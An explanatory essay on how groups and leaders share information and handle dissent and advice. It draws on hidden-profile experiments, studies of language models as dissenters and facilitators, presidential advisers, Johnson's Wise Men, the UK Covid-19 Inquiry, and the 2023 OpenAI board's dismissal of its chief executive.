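The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first hidden-profile experiment in 1985, with groups of four choosing among candidates for political office. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83 per cent of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the facts, but only 18 per cent did when the facts were divided among the members to form a hidden profile.

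Later experiments repeatedly produced the same result. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more of the facts everybody knew than of the facts only one member knew, by two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had full information.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009) combined 72 studies in *Information Sharing and Team Performance* and found that teams that shared more information performed better. Structured discussion increased sharing. Teams whose members differed more from one another shared less, so the teams with the most to gain from sharing may be the least inclined to do it.

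Researchers design hidden profiles so that the facts everyone knows point to the wrong choice, and nobody knows how often real committees face one. Often the shared facts point to the right choice. When they don't, members make correlated errors that a vote cannot correct.

### Memory and money

Participants in these experiments might not care enough to share everything. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2009), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, tested this by paying for good choices. Students in groups of four earned a dollar for each good rating of the candidate they chose and lost 50 cents for each bad one. They studied the ratings on sheets, handed the sheets in and then met. Only 2 of 18 groups found the best candidate, fewer than expected from random guessing. When students could take their sheets into the meeting, all 12 groups found the best one. Those rounds came last, so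 practice may have helped a little, but hardly enough to explain the improvement.

The students had forgotten too much. Lightle and colleagues calculated that each member needed to remember at least 58 per cent of their facts for the group to have an even chance of succeeding, and the students remembered about 33 per cent. When the researchers cut the number of facts by more than half, members remembered 85 per cent correctly. If the groups had pooled everything they remembered, 78 per cent should have succeeded, but only 35 per cent did.

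Most of that gap came from facts that members remembered wrongly. If one member misremembers a fact during discussion, the other three can correct it only if they knew it too. In a hidden profile, this favours the wrong answer because shared facts get corrected and private ones don't. Lightle and colleagues suggest that groups spend so long on shared facts partly because they are sorting out conflicting memories of them.

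A board that can consult its papers is in a better position than students working from memory, but a member of a crisis cabinet may know something only from a telephone call that morning. The students also knew exactly how much each fact was worth, whereas real decision-makers can agree on the facts and still disagree about how much they matter.

### Disagreement before the discussion

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked whether groups pool their facts better when members start out disagreeing. Students read about four applicants for an airline pilot job and privately chose a favourite. The researchers put them into groups of three according to those choices. The best applicant had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of the file, in which the best applicant looked worse than the rest. The groups had to agree unanimously,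 and the researchers told them that one applicant was clearly the best.

| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups | Found the best applicant |
|---|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong applicant | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody was right | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

The groups in the second row could not have succeeded under majority rule, or any other rule that picks among the members' first choices. Yet a quarter of them did succeed, by discussing the applicants and choosing one whom no member had initially supported. The groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, against 15 minutes and 54 per cent for the groups that agreed. One of the groups that agreed exchanged no facts before choosing. Having a single dissenter helped as much as having three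 different opinions.

The gain from disagreement when nobody was right is less certain than the other results. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as that between 7 and 26 per cent about four times in a hundred, and nearly three-quarters of the groups that disagreed with nobody right still failed. Stasser and Titus had tested the same idea in 1985 and found no benefit, though the facts produced the intended disagreement in at most 15 of their 57 groups.

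The groups also knew that a right answer existed, which gave them a reason to keep looking. A board that agrees at the start of a meeting has no such assurance, and may take its agreement as a reason to finish early.

### Can a group appoint a dissenter?

If nobody in a group disagrees, the leader can appoint a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favoured option regardless of their own view. The Catholic Church created such a post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and abolished it in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who sincerely believed she was a fraud.

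The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that assigning someone to disagree can replace dissent from a person who believes it. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, participants discussed by computer how much money an injured person should receive. They all favoured a low sum, and the replies they read were scripted. In some groups, one apparent member argued for a high sum out of conviction. In others, the same member gave the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. When participants then listed their thoughts, those who had faced the sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their own position.

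For the second experiment, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*) had an accomplice argue against the majority on a management problem, again with the same words in every condition. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to agree with the majority, and one known to believe what she was arguing. Only participants who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones.

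Part of the explanation may be that sincere objections are evidence. Suppose a sincere sceptic objects to 70 per cent of dangerous plans and 30 per cent of safe ones. An objection should then multiply the odds of danger by about 2.3. If an advocate objects to every plan, the group can learn from the arguments but not from the fact that the advocate objected. Friedman and Zeckhauser used similar reasoning to give less weight to the sceptical "Red Team" consulted before the Abbottabad raid.

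But this cannot explain why the advocate who was known to be sincere also failed. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a part because they cannot change that person's mind. Her experiments did not test this explanation. If she is right, a chair who names a real doubter the official devil's advocate may weaken the doubt's influence. President Johnson's joking name for Bill Moyers, "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", could have had the same effect.

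Nemeth measured the thoughts and solutions that individuals wrote down afterwards, but having more ideas does not guarantee a better decision. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied a problem closer to those organisations face. They tested whether 201 employees and managers, in groups of three, searched mainly for information that supported the option their group favoured. Real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did, partly by making members less confident.

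Other experiments make the devil's advocate look better. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared groups of business students who made a strategic decision by seeking consensus, using a devil's advocate, or using dialectical inquiry, in which one side presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The devil's advocate and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations than consensus did. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk combined the research on devil's advocates in 1990 and found that people exposed to one made better judgements than people who were not.

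Most of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no advocate, while Nemeth compared one with a sincere dissenter. An appointed critic can therefore be better than none but worse than a sincere one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also note that techniques such as devil's advocacy organise the discussion, so this structure may have produced some of the gain attributed to dissent.

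There is little evidence on which technique is better. Schweiger and his colleagues found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than a devil's advocate did. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, found the reverse with 25 groups, and their devil's advocate groups took longer.

An appointed critic may work best in a group that already disagrees. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied whether groups that repeatedly divided money between two options would keep backing a losing one. This tendency was weaker in groups that both disagreed at the start and had a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role gave members who already had doubts a chance to voice them.

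### What dissent costs, and why people keep quiet

Dissent takes time. The extra eleven minutes in the pilot experiment would be trivial for a board that meets every quarter, but the managers at Thiokol had only half an hour. Schweiger's consensus groups were also more satisfied and more willing to accept their decisions than the groups that had argued, which matters when the same people must carry out the plan.

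Dissent is usually hardest on the dissenter. Macmillan Learning's *Mitt Romney and the Social Psychology of Dissent* recounts an early experiment by the psychologist Stanley Schachter, in which groups discussed how to treat a fictional young delinquent. Most members wanted leniency, but Schachter's accomplice held out for harsh discipline. The others argued with him at first, then ignored him, and afterwards said they disliked him. Assigning someone to dissent may not remove the discomfort. Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* describes a 2014 study in which people assigned to criticise others felt that their own place in the group was under threat.

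A powerful chair makes dissent even harder. Schlesinger put his objections to the Bay of Pigs plan mostly in writing, and Thiokol's engineers said nothing when a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed. In the missile crisis, members of Kennedy's advisory group did name the blockade's worst danger, but their colleagues carried on without addressing it.

A low halting threshold can lose much of its benefit if members keep their doubts to themselves. In the earlier example of five members who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the group catches 97 per cent of dangers if two votes can stop a plan. If each member who sees the danger keeps quiet half the time, it catches only 57 per cent. Lowering the threshold to one vote would raise the figure to 88 per cent, but members have most reason to keep quiet when they would be objecting alone.

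Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, created a small version of such a hierarchy. They divided 48 Koreans into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a cautious choice and the junior's a bold one, and the seniors could award the junior a bonus of 5,000 won, a few dollars. On a seven-point scale of how safe they felt to disagree (psychological safety), juniors rated themselves at 3.67 and seniors at 5.94. Some of that gap may come from juniors being outnumbered three to one, which the design did not separate from rank. Even so, the gap appeared when juniors risked only a small bonus, which is a much weaker threat than losing a career.

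### Language models as dissenters

A language model might be able to raise objections that a junior member will not raise for fear of harming their career. Lee and colleagues had each of their 12 groups hold one discussion without a model and one in which OpenAI's GPT-4o joined the chat. About every eight messages, GPT-4o posted a message that gently challenged the view most members seemed to hold.

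Average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 with the model present, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety rose from 5.38 to 5.65, a change small enough to be due to chance. The tasks, choosing a team leader and a contractor, had no right answer, so the ratings measure how people felt about their decisions, not whether the decisions improved.

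*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to 96 people in 24 groups. In half the groups the model made its own counterarguments, as before. In the other half the junior could also write privately to the model, which would rephrase the message and post it as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell when an objection came from the junior.

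The researchers expected the hidden channel to make juniors feel safer, but their psychological safety fell from 4.25 in discussions without a model to 3.17, and they felt more marginalised. They were also less satisfied with the outcome, at 3.25, than juniors whose groups heard only the model's own counterarguments, at 5.08. Interviews suggest this was because juniors watched the group dismiss their ideas and could not defend them without revealing whose they were. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the experiment, the final choice matched the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time.

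Only 12 juniors used the hidden channel, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Several of the juniors' average ratings are identical in the two papers, which suggests that the later one includes the earlier groups, so the better result for open counterarguments is not independent confirmation of the 2025 finding. But both experiments point to the same weakness in anonymous objections. Anonymity protects the objector by removing the person whom colleagues would have to answer, and having to answer that person is much of what gives a sincere objection its force.

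Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested a language model as a facilitator on a task with a right answer. They gave 281 online groups of five a hidden profile about which of three invented cities should host a sporting event. They randomly assigned each group to one of four conditions: no help, a written request to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. The model had none of the facts. It prompted quiet members by name and kept track of the pros and cons.

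| | No help | Message | Human facilitator | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which every member added a fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that would have chosen the best city by counting the facts they mentioned | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the model mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help, but 23 per cent of them chose correctly, compared with 31 per cent of groups without help. That difference could easily be chance. With about 70 groups in each condition, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about 6, so a large benefit is unlikely.

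The middle row of the table shows that many of these groups had mentioned enough facts to find the best city and chose another one anyway. They gave more weight to facts about the city that had looked best at the start than to facts about the best one. The students in Lightle's second experiment almost always chose the candidate with the highest score on their checklist. They had money at stake and knew the value of each fact, whereas Alsobay's participants earned a flat fee and had to judge each fact for themselves.

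The model in that experiment encouraged people to speak but did not argue against the favourite, so it was a facilitator, not a dissenter. None of these three experiments combined a model's counterarguments with a task that had a right answer. GPT-4o is also far weaker than the models available at the end of 2026, and a stronger one could spot a hidden profile in the transcript and warn the group. The group might still not act on the warning, since the seniors who ignored an argument did so because an AI had made it, not because they found it weak.

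### Procedures that follow

Members can write down their judgements privately before anyone speaks. This reveals any disagreement, which helped in the pilot experiment, before the chair's opinion can silence anyone. Two members who each think they are the only doubter may learn that they are not, and that together they have enough votes to stop the plan. In a group of five, colleagues can often guess who wrote what, so the chair should avoid asking.

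A private vote alone would not have helped the three officials, because all three would have voted to go ahead. Members should therefore also write down the facts behind their judgement, especially any that colleagues may not have, and the group should see these facts before the votes. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, Nemeth says that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90 per cent of the time. A group that starts by counting votes may spend the rest of the meeting settling on the majority's choice.

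Members should also be able to see the facts, sorted by option, throughout the discussion. Memory was the main obstacle for Lightle's students, and *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that people who listed and organised all the information were more likely to identify the best option. According to the same paper, people cling to a faulty first preference even when deciding alone, so it may be safer to ask members to estimate the danger than to give a verdict they will want to defend. No experiment has tested this whole sequence on a decision with extreme stakes.

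Leaders can also choose members who already disagree. Nemeth points out that presidents often pick cabinet members who differ in sex and race but share an outlook, because they want loyalty. Asking candidates for their views on the group's hardest question would reveal more than their biographies do. Choosing dissenters fails if the leader picks one who is easy to ignore.

When everyone sincerely agrees, the group can still ask for a written case against its plan. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff spend several days writing arguments against a purchase they have already decided to make, then answer questions about them. She considers this the closest substitute for a real dissenter, but cites no experiment comparing the two. A group in a crisis may not have several days, and a memo written by people who have already made up their minds can become a formality.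 The writers would have a reason to take it seriously if the group agreed in advance not to proceed until someone had answered the memo's main objections.

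## When do outside advisers help?

A group whose members all agree can look outside for someone who doesn't. An outside adviser, who gives information or an opinion but has no vote, may know things the members don't and may owe the leader nothing. In the Cuban missile crisis, Dean Acheson, who held no office, argued for an air strike after most of Kennedy's group had settled on a blockade. An adviser can help only if the group gives the advice some weight, and psychologists have measured how much weight people give to advice.

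### How far people move towards advice

In the usual experiment, a participant estimates a quantity, sees somebody else's estimate and then gives a final answer. Researchers measure the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (adviser's answer − first answer)

In 1997 Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found that people moved about 20 to 30 per cent of the way towards an adviser's estimate. Someone who dates an event to 1900, hears an adviser say 1850 and settles on 1885 has moved 30 per cent of the way, giving the advice a weight of 0.3. In 2000 Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger reported similar discounting in experiments on dating historical events. Yaniv and Kleinberger thought people favoured their own estimates because they knew the reasons behind them but saw only the adviser's conclusion. Other psychologists think that people overrate their own judgement, or that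 they stay too close to the first number they thought of.

Discounting advice reduces accuracy more with some advisers than with others. In the table, a person's own estimate has an average squared error of 100. The person and the adviser make independent errors, and neither consistently estimates too high or too low.

| Adviser's squared error | Keep own estimate | Give advice a weight of 0.3 | Average the two |
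|---|---|---|---|
| 25 (a much better judge) | 100 | 51 | 31 |
| 100 (equally good) | 100 | 58 | 50 |
| 300 (a much worse judge) | 100 | 76 | 100 |

Giving an equally good adviser's estimate a steady weight of 0.3 captures most of the benefit of averaging it with one's own. But in 2009 Jack Soll and Richard Larrick showed that 0.3, the typical weight, is an average across occasions. People often pick one of the two estimates, usually their own, and at other times average them. Someone who keeps their own estimate seven times in ten and adopts the adviser's the other three also has an average weight of 0.3, but gains nothing if the two are equally good, because picking one estimate doesn't let their errors offset each other. Averaging is safer for anyone who can't tell who the better judge is. It beats keeping one's own estimate unless the adviser's squared error is more than three times as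 large. With four equally good advisers, a person's own estimate should count for only a fifth.

Averaging in an adviser's estimate doesn't help if the adviser has made the same mistake as the group for the same reason. Averaging suits estimates better than recommendations. A leader can sensibly average two estimates of the chance that an invasion will fail, but invading with half the force may be worse than invading with all of it or not invading.

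Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison and colleagues reported in 2011 that professionals who rated themselves as more powerful took less advice, according to their co-workers, apparently because they were more confident. In one of their experiments, participants made to feel powerful also gave less accurate final answers. Francesca Gino and Don Moore found in 2007 that people gave advice too little weight on easy questions and too much on hard ones. A head of government who ignores advice about politics may therefore defer too readily to advice about virology. Most of these experiments used questions with a checkable numerical answer and little at stake, so they are a better guide to the direction of such errors than to their size in a cabinet.

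### Hawkish and dovish advisers

A leader who makes the final decision could ignore advisers or choose only those who already agree. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, checked whether American presidents did so. They collected the records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988 and split them into 104,504 remarks by 1,134 people.

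The researchers estimated how hawkish each person was, meaning how readily he or she favoured force. They used Cold War surveys in which members of the foreign policy elite had answered 15 questions on matters such as using force to contain communism. They trained a statistical model to predict those answers from facts such as party, education and combat service, and then applied it to the people in the meetings. Judging hawkishness from the positions people took in the meetings would have been circular. Each meeting's score was the average hawkishness of its advisers, with more weight on those who spoke more.

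In a sample of 258 meetings, about one in three of the presidents' remarks asked someone else for information, ideas or recommendations, and participants disagreed openly in 64 per cent of the meetings. People at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely than those at the 20th to recommend using force or coercion.

The presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries in these meetings. Of these, 702 were conflictual, such as making threats or using force, and 248 were cooperative. The predicted number of conflictual decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 with the most dovish set of advisers to 0.42 with the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness made no clear difference, but with only eight presidents the study could easily have missed an effect.

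A president who already wanted a confrontation might have invited more hawks, so Jost and colleagues accounted for each meeting's agenda and compared meetings within the same administration. In a separate analysis that did not use the meetings, they found that the United States got into more militarised disputes in months when its most senior advisers were more hawkish. These checks make it less likely that presidents simply chose advisers to match their plans, but they cannot rule this out as random assignment would. The estimate compares the two extremes of the range, so replacing one adviser would have a much smaller effect. Eisenhower's administration accounts for 417 of the 950 decisions.

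The study measures which way advisers push, not whether they were right. A leader who appoints more hawks or more doves changes the threshold for action, which makes either mistaken action or mistaken inaction less likely and the other more likely.

### Can experienced advisers make up for an inexperienced leader?

Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, argues that a seasoned team cannot replace a seasoned leader. Experienced leaders can monitor advisers better. Experience also affects whether leaders can credibly delegate to expert advisers, and so how much information those advisers gather. It also affects whether leaders can draw on varied advice and how strongly they prefer policies that look certain.

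Saunders compares the American wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, which involved many of the same officials under two presidents. George H. W. Bush had been director of the CIA and vice president, while his son George W. Bush had been governor of Texas. Saunders concludes that the father's experience restrained these officials, while the son's inexperience made his advisers' biases worse.

The comparison holds an unusual number of things constant, but the first war aimed to drive an army out of Kuwait, and the second to overthrow a government soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Jost and colleagues found no similar pattern in their own records, where hawkish advisers swayed experienced presidents about as much as inexperienced ones. Both results could be right, because an inexperienced leader may be no easier to push towards war but less likely to notice that the advisers have not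 planned for what comes after it.

### A neutral manager of the debate

If advisers have settled leanings, a leader needs several advisers and some way to give each a fair hearing. In 1972 the American political scientist Alexander George proposed a system for this called multiple advocacy. Advisers with different views argue in front of the leader for options they believe in, unlike devil's advocates, and the leader then decides.

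George did not think disagreement alone was enough, because one department's option may win only because that department has more staff, better information or a more persuasive head. He wanted the leader to help organise the debate and allow enough time for it. He also wanted a neutral manager, whom he called a custodian. In Washington, the national security adviser would do this job. The custodian strengthens the weaker side, finds someone to argue for a neglected option, opens new channels of information and arranges independent checks on the assumptions all sides share. A custodian who also promotes a policy, speaks for the government or runs operations has a reason to favour one side.

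An adviser who manages the debate and works close to the president may find it hard to stay neutral. In the Cuban missile crisis, McGeorge Bundy reopened the case for an air strike when others thought the matter settled, as a good manager of the debate might, but he also argued hard against trading the missiles in Turkey. Open debate also takes time, and advisers who lose an argument may continue it through the press. A leader who has already decided can hold the debate just for show.

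George's custodian would have had to do more than the facilitators in the online hidden-profile experiment, who only encouraged members to share facts. The custodian would also have had to notice that the group was overrating its early favourite and commission someone to say so.

### Johnson's "Wise Men"

President Johnson twice asked much the same group of outsiders about Vietnam, less than five months apart, and received opposite advice. The group, known as the Wise Men, were mostly retired officials and generals, including Acheson, Bundy, Douglas Dillon and General Omar Bradley.

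On the evening of 1 November 1967, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and George Carver, a CIA specialist on Vietnam, gave an encouraging account of the war to the Wise Men, a group of outside advisers to President Johnson. The next day the group advised Johnson to persevere and to explain the progress better to the public. Nobody recommended withdrawal. On 1 November Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had also given Johnson a memorandum that proposed freezing troop numbers and halting the bombing of North Vietnam, but McNamara later wrote that the Wise Men never saw it.

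They met again on 25 March 1968, with a few new members, including General Matthew Ridgway and Cyrus Vance. This time the briefers were Carver, General William DePuy and Philip Habib, a State Department official who knew South Vietnam's politics well. Habib said that real progress might take five years or more. DePuy described the enemy's heavy losses. Arthur Goldberg, the ambassador to the United Nations, added the likely number of wounded to the reported dead, found that the total exceeded the enemy's estimated strength, and asked whom the Americans were still fighting. The next day most of the group told Johnson that the United States should begin to disengage. Bradley, Maxwell Taylor and a few others disagreed. Johnson reportedly complained that somebody had "poisoned the well", and had Carver and DePuy repeat their briefings to him. On 31 March he limited the bombing and announced that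 he would not run for re-election.

Other things had changed besides the briefings. At the end of January communist forces had attacked cities across South Vietnam in the Tet offensive, and the military had asked for about 200,000 more troops. Acheson had begun his own inquiries in February, after telling Johnson that he did not trust what the Joint Chiefs were saying. Some members would probably have changed their minds whatever they heard that evening.

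Even so, the advisers' agreement in November gave Johnson weaker evidence than it seemed to. When a dozen distinguished people hear the same account on one evening and then agree, their agreement may add little to it. Their errors are correlated, and their reputations make those errors more persuasive. Whoever controls the briefing therefore shapes the advice, often without intending to mislead. Wheeler, for example, presumably believed what he said. An adviser can resist this by questioning officials below the top and reading their papers, as Acheson did. A leader can help by giving outsiders the most pessimistic internal memorandum along with the official briefing.

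### Scientists and ministers in the pandemic

The British government's handling of Covid-19 tested outside advice for two years, when the stakes were extreme and the facts were, at first, highly ambiguous. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry on 20 November 2025, describes it in detail. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the inquiry.

Ministers got their scientific advice mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, chaired it with Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Between January 2020 and February 2022 it met 105 times, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Much smaller groups made many of the decisions. In April 2020, when the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was ill, four ministers formed a "Quad", which later settled the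 approach to ending the first lockdown.

**Recruitment.** SAGE has no permanent members. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list with SAGE's secretariat, and Vallance told the Inquiry there was a tendency to appoint experts who were already "known". Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, said two London institutions dominated the modelling subgroup, which made its advice less robust. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural subgroup, said only people who could take a lot of time away from their jobs could contribute much. Whitty warned that SAGE would grow too large for real debate if it tried to represent everybody.

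Some of the government's questions to its scientists were too vague to answer, and others were more detailed than the evidence allowed. The modellers received more requests for specific scenarios than they could handle. Ministers also did not tell scientists clearly what they were trying to achieve or what they had ruled out. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said that in early March 2020 the modelling subgroup spent too little time on lockdowns because he did not know whether such measures were politically acceptable. While the Wise Men had heard too rosy an account of the facts, the modellers guessed what ministers would accept, and an option that might have saved lives got less study.

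SAGE's minutes gave one agreed view and left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, thought this gave ministers too few options. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister who heard several scientific opinions would ask which one to believe and end up relying on one person. Obama's confusion before the Abbottabad raid lends some support to Van-Tam's view. Hallett concluded that the consensus method had worked on balance, but that minutes should state how confident the group is, explain the main uncertainties and set out a range of options. That would address much of Woolhouse's objection without leaving ministers to choose between scientists.

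**Understanding.** Nearly everything SAGE told ministers went through Vallance and Whitty, so ministers rarely questioned the other scientists. Vallance wrote in his diary that Johnson found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Ministers also mistook scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions, for forecasts. Yet they said they were "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The phrase obscured that scientists could only advise and that ministers were also weighing economic and social costs. Hallett thinks it may have contributed to the abuse some scientists received.

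Johnson did look for other opinions, and on 20 September 2020 he heard from scientists who disagreed with the mainstream advice and from Sweden's state epidemiologist. But nobody managed the argument between health and the economy as George's custodian would have done. There was no economic equivalent of SAGE, and the Treasury did not model the overall cost of a lockdown, which it thought impossible to estimate. A paper written for the chancellor that month called a short "circuit breaker" lockdown "catastrophic" and advised him to resist it, without analysing what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising. Alex Thomas, an expert witness, described the process as a "tug-of-war" between departments.

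A central Covid-19 Taskforce, created in May 2020, gradually improved this by combining the evidence for ministers. But Helen MacNamara, then deputy cabinet secretary, said that its officials came to argue for particular decisions, and that ministers no longer heard the balancing arguments other departments would have made.

### Whose voices counted

The Covid Inquiry found a "toxic and chaotic" culture at the centre of the government. Markson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports its conclusion that louder voices prevailed while others, particularly women's, often went unheard, which harmed decisions. An internal review had warned Johnson in May 2020 of bad behaviour by senior people. MacNamara recalled a perception that at least nine in ten of the people able to make themselves heard in meetings were men. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, said that in March 2020 Johnson changed his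 mind about strict measures depending on whom he had spoken to last. A leader who does this follows one adviser at a time instead of averaging their advice.

The Cabinet was more varied than the inner circle, but it often approved decisions that others had already made. Ministers learned of England's second lockdown only hours before it was announced. Johnson and Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, told the Inquiry that the Cabinet did make the key decisions, but Michael Gove, a member of the Quad, admitted that it had sometimes been involved too late. Hallett sided with the critics and suggested that involving the Cabinet more might have led to earlier action.

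The Inquiry's comparison of the four nations gives that suggestion little support. The Welsh Cabinet took full part in decisions throughout, yet Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate in the United Kingdom from August to December 2020. In Scotland, a few ministers around Nicola Sturgeon made most of the decisions, and the country avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn by acting quickly with local measures. Wales and Scotland differ in many other ways, so this does not show that wide consultation causes more deaths.

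### What delay cost

Johnson announced the first lockdown on 23 March 2020. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement on the day the report was published, Hallett called the response "too little, too late". She said the evidence suggested that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000.

That figure comes from a model, because nobody could observe what would have happened with an earlier lockdown. In 2021 a team led from Imperial College London estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a plausible range of 15,900 to 38,400. On that range, it could have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. The estimate also depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. Many had already begun to avoid one another before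 the lockdown, and the Inquiry notes that most models cannot predict such changes. The direction of the estimate is much more certain than its size, because infections were growing exponentially. If they double every four days, waiting a fortnight for better data multiplies them by about 11.

The government delayed for a long time in both March and the autumn, but the advice failed for a different reason each time. The BBC reported that in early 2020 key advisers had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and overestimated their ability to control it. Vallance said scientists had been wrong to think that limited measures could produce a manageable wave. Ministers might have found the mistake sooner if they had questioned SAGE more closely. By September the advice was good, but ministers did not take it. Johnson announced the second lockdown on 31 October, six weeks after he was first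 advised to impose new restrictions. Christina Pagel, a mathematician who belonged to a rival group called Independent SAGE, quotes Edmunds on that period: "We let this second wave happen." Recruiting better advisers to SAGE might have helped in March but would have done little in September.

The inquiry worked with hindsight, and it could not compare Downing Street with an equally noisy government that happened to act early. Many of its witnesses also had reputations to defend or old quarrels with one another. The report's judgement on the autumn is less affected by hindsight than its judgement on March, because by autumn ministers had written advice and the experience of the first wave.

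### The recommendations and the government's response

Hallett made 19 recommendations. On advice, she recommended that the Government Office for Science, which runs SAGE, keep a register of willing experts and refresh it through open applications. She also wanted it to invite representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland from the start, and to give advisers proper terms, including pay for long absences from their jobs. She recommended that governments publish technical advice, including economic advice, as early as possible. Each government should also, she said, set up a central taskforce and clearly defined committees for strategy and operations, and give the Cabinet a real role. Her call for minutes to show confidence levels and options appears only in the body of the report, so the government did not have to answer it as a formal recommendation.

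Before the report appeared, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science, 2024) told the Inquiry that SAGE's structure was sound and effective. In March 2026 the UK Government (2026) replied that it broadly agreed with the report's recommendations. It had already changed its guidance so that the three devolved governments' chief scientific advisers can observe SAGE from the start. Its crisis handbook now recommends two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations. The government promised to refresh its existing register of experts during 2026 and to update the terms for advisers by 2027.

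The UK Government was more cautious about openness. It described open calls for experts as a longer-term ambition, because assessing many applicants would take time and money. It also argued that publishing some advice could do harm in an emergency. Under its guidance, SAGE will publish minutes and papers "as and when appropriate", a weaker commitment than the routine publication at the earliest opportunity that Hallett called for. The chief scientific adviser still has the final say over who attends SAGE and remains its main link to ministers, jointly with the chief medical officer in a health emergency. A future prime minister will therefore depend heavily on one or two people to choose the experts and explain their advice, and will need another way to find out which experts were left out.

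## Who can stop a frontier AI company, and what happened when a board tried?

Ministers could ignore SAGE because its scientists had no vote, but an oversight body has formal power to question, delay or stop what a company does. At frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI, this body may be a handful of directors or trustees. They may have to judge whether a new system is too dangerous to release when specialists disagree about the evidence. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days it agreed to take him back.

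### Four directors and a memo

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. It later set up a business that could raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

The board started 2023 with nine directors, and three left during the year without being replaced. The remaining six were Altman; Greg Brockman, the board's chair and the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three people from outside the company, who were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. A majority of six is four, so the board could dismiss Altman against his and Brockman's wishes only if the other four all agreed. If each of them independently had a 70 per cent chance of supporting a justified dismissal, all four would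 do so 24 per cent of the time.

Sutskever described the preparations under oath in October 2025, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo for the three outside directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He sent it as a disappearing message because he feared a leak. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned.

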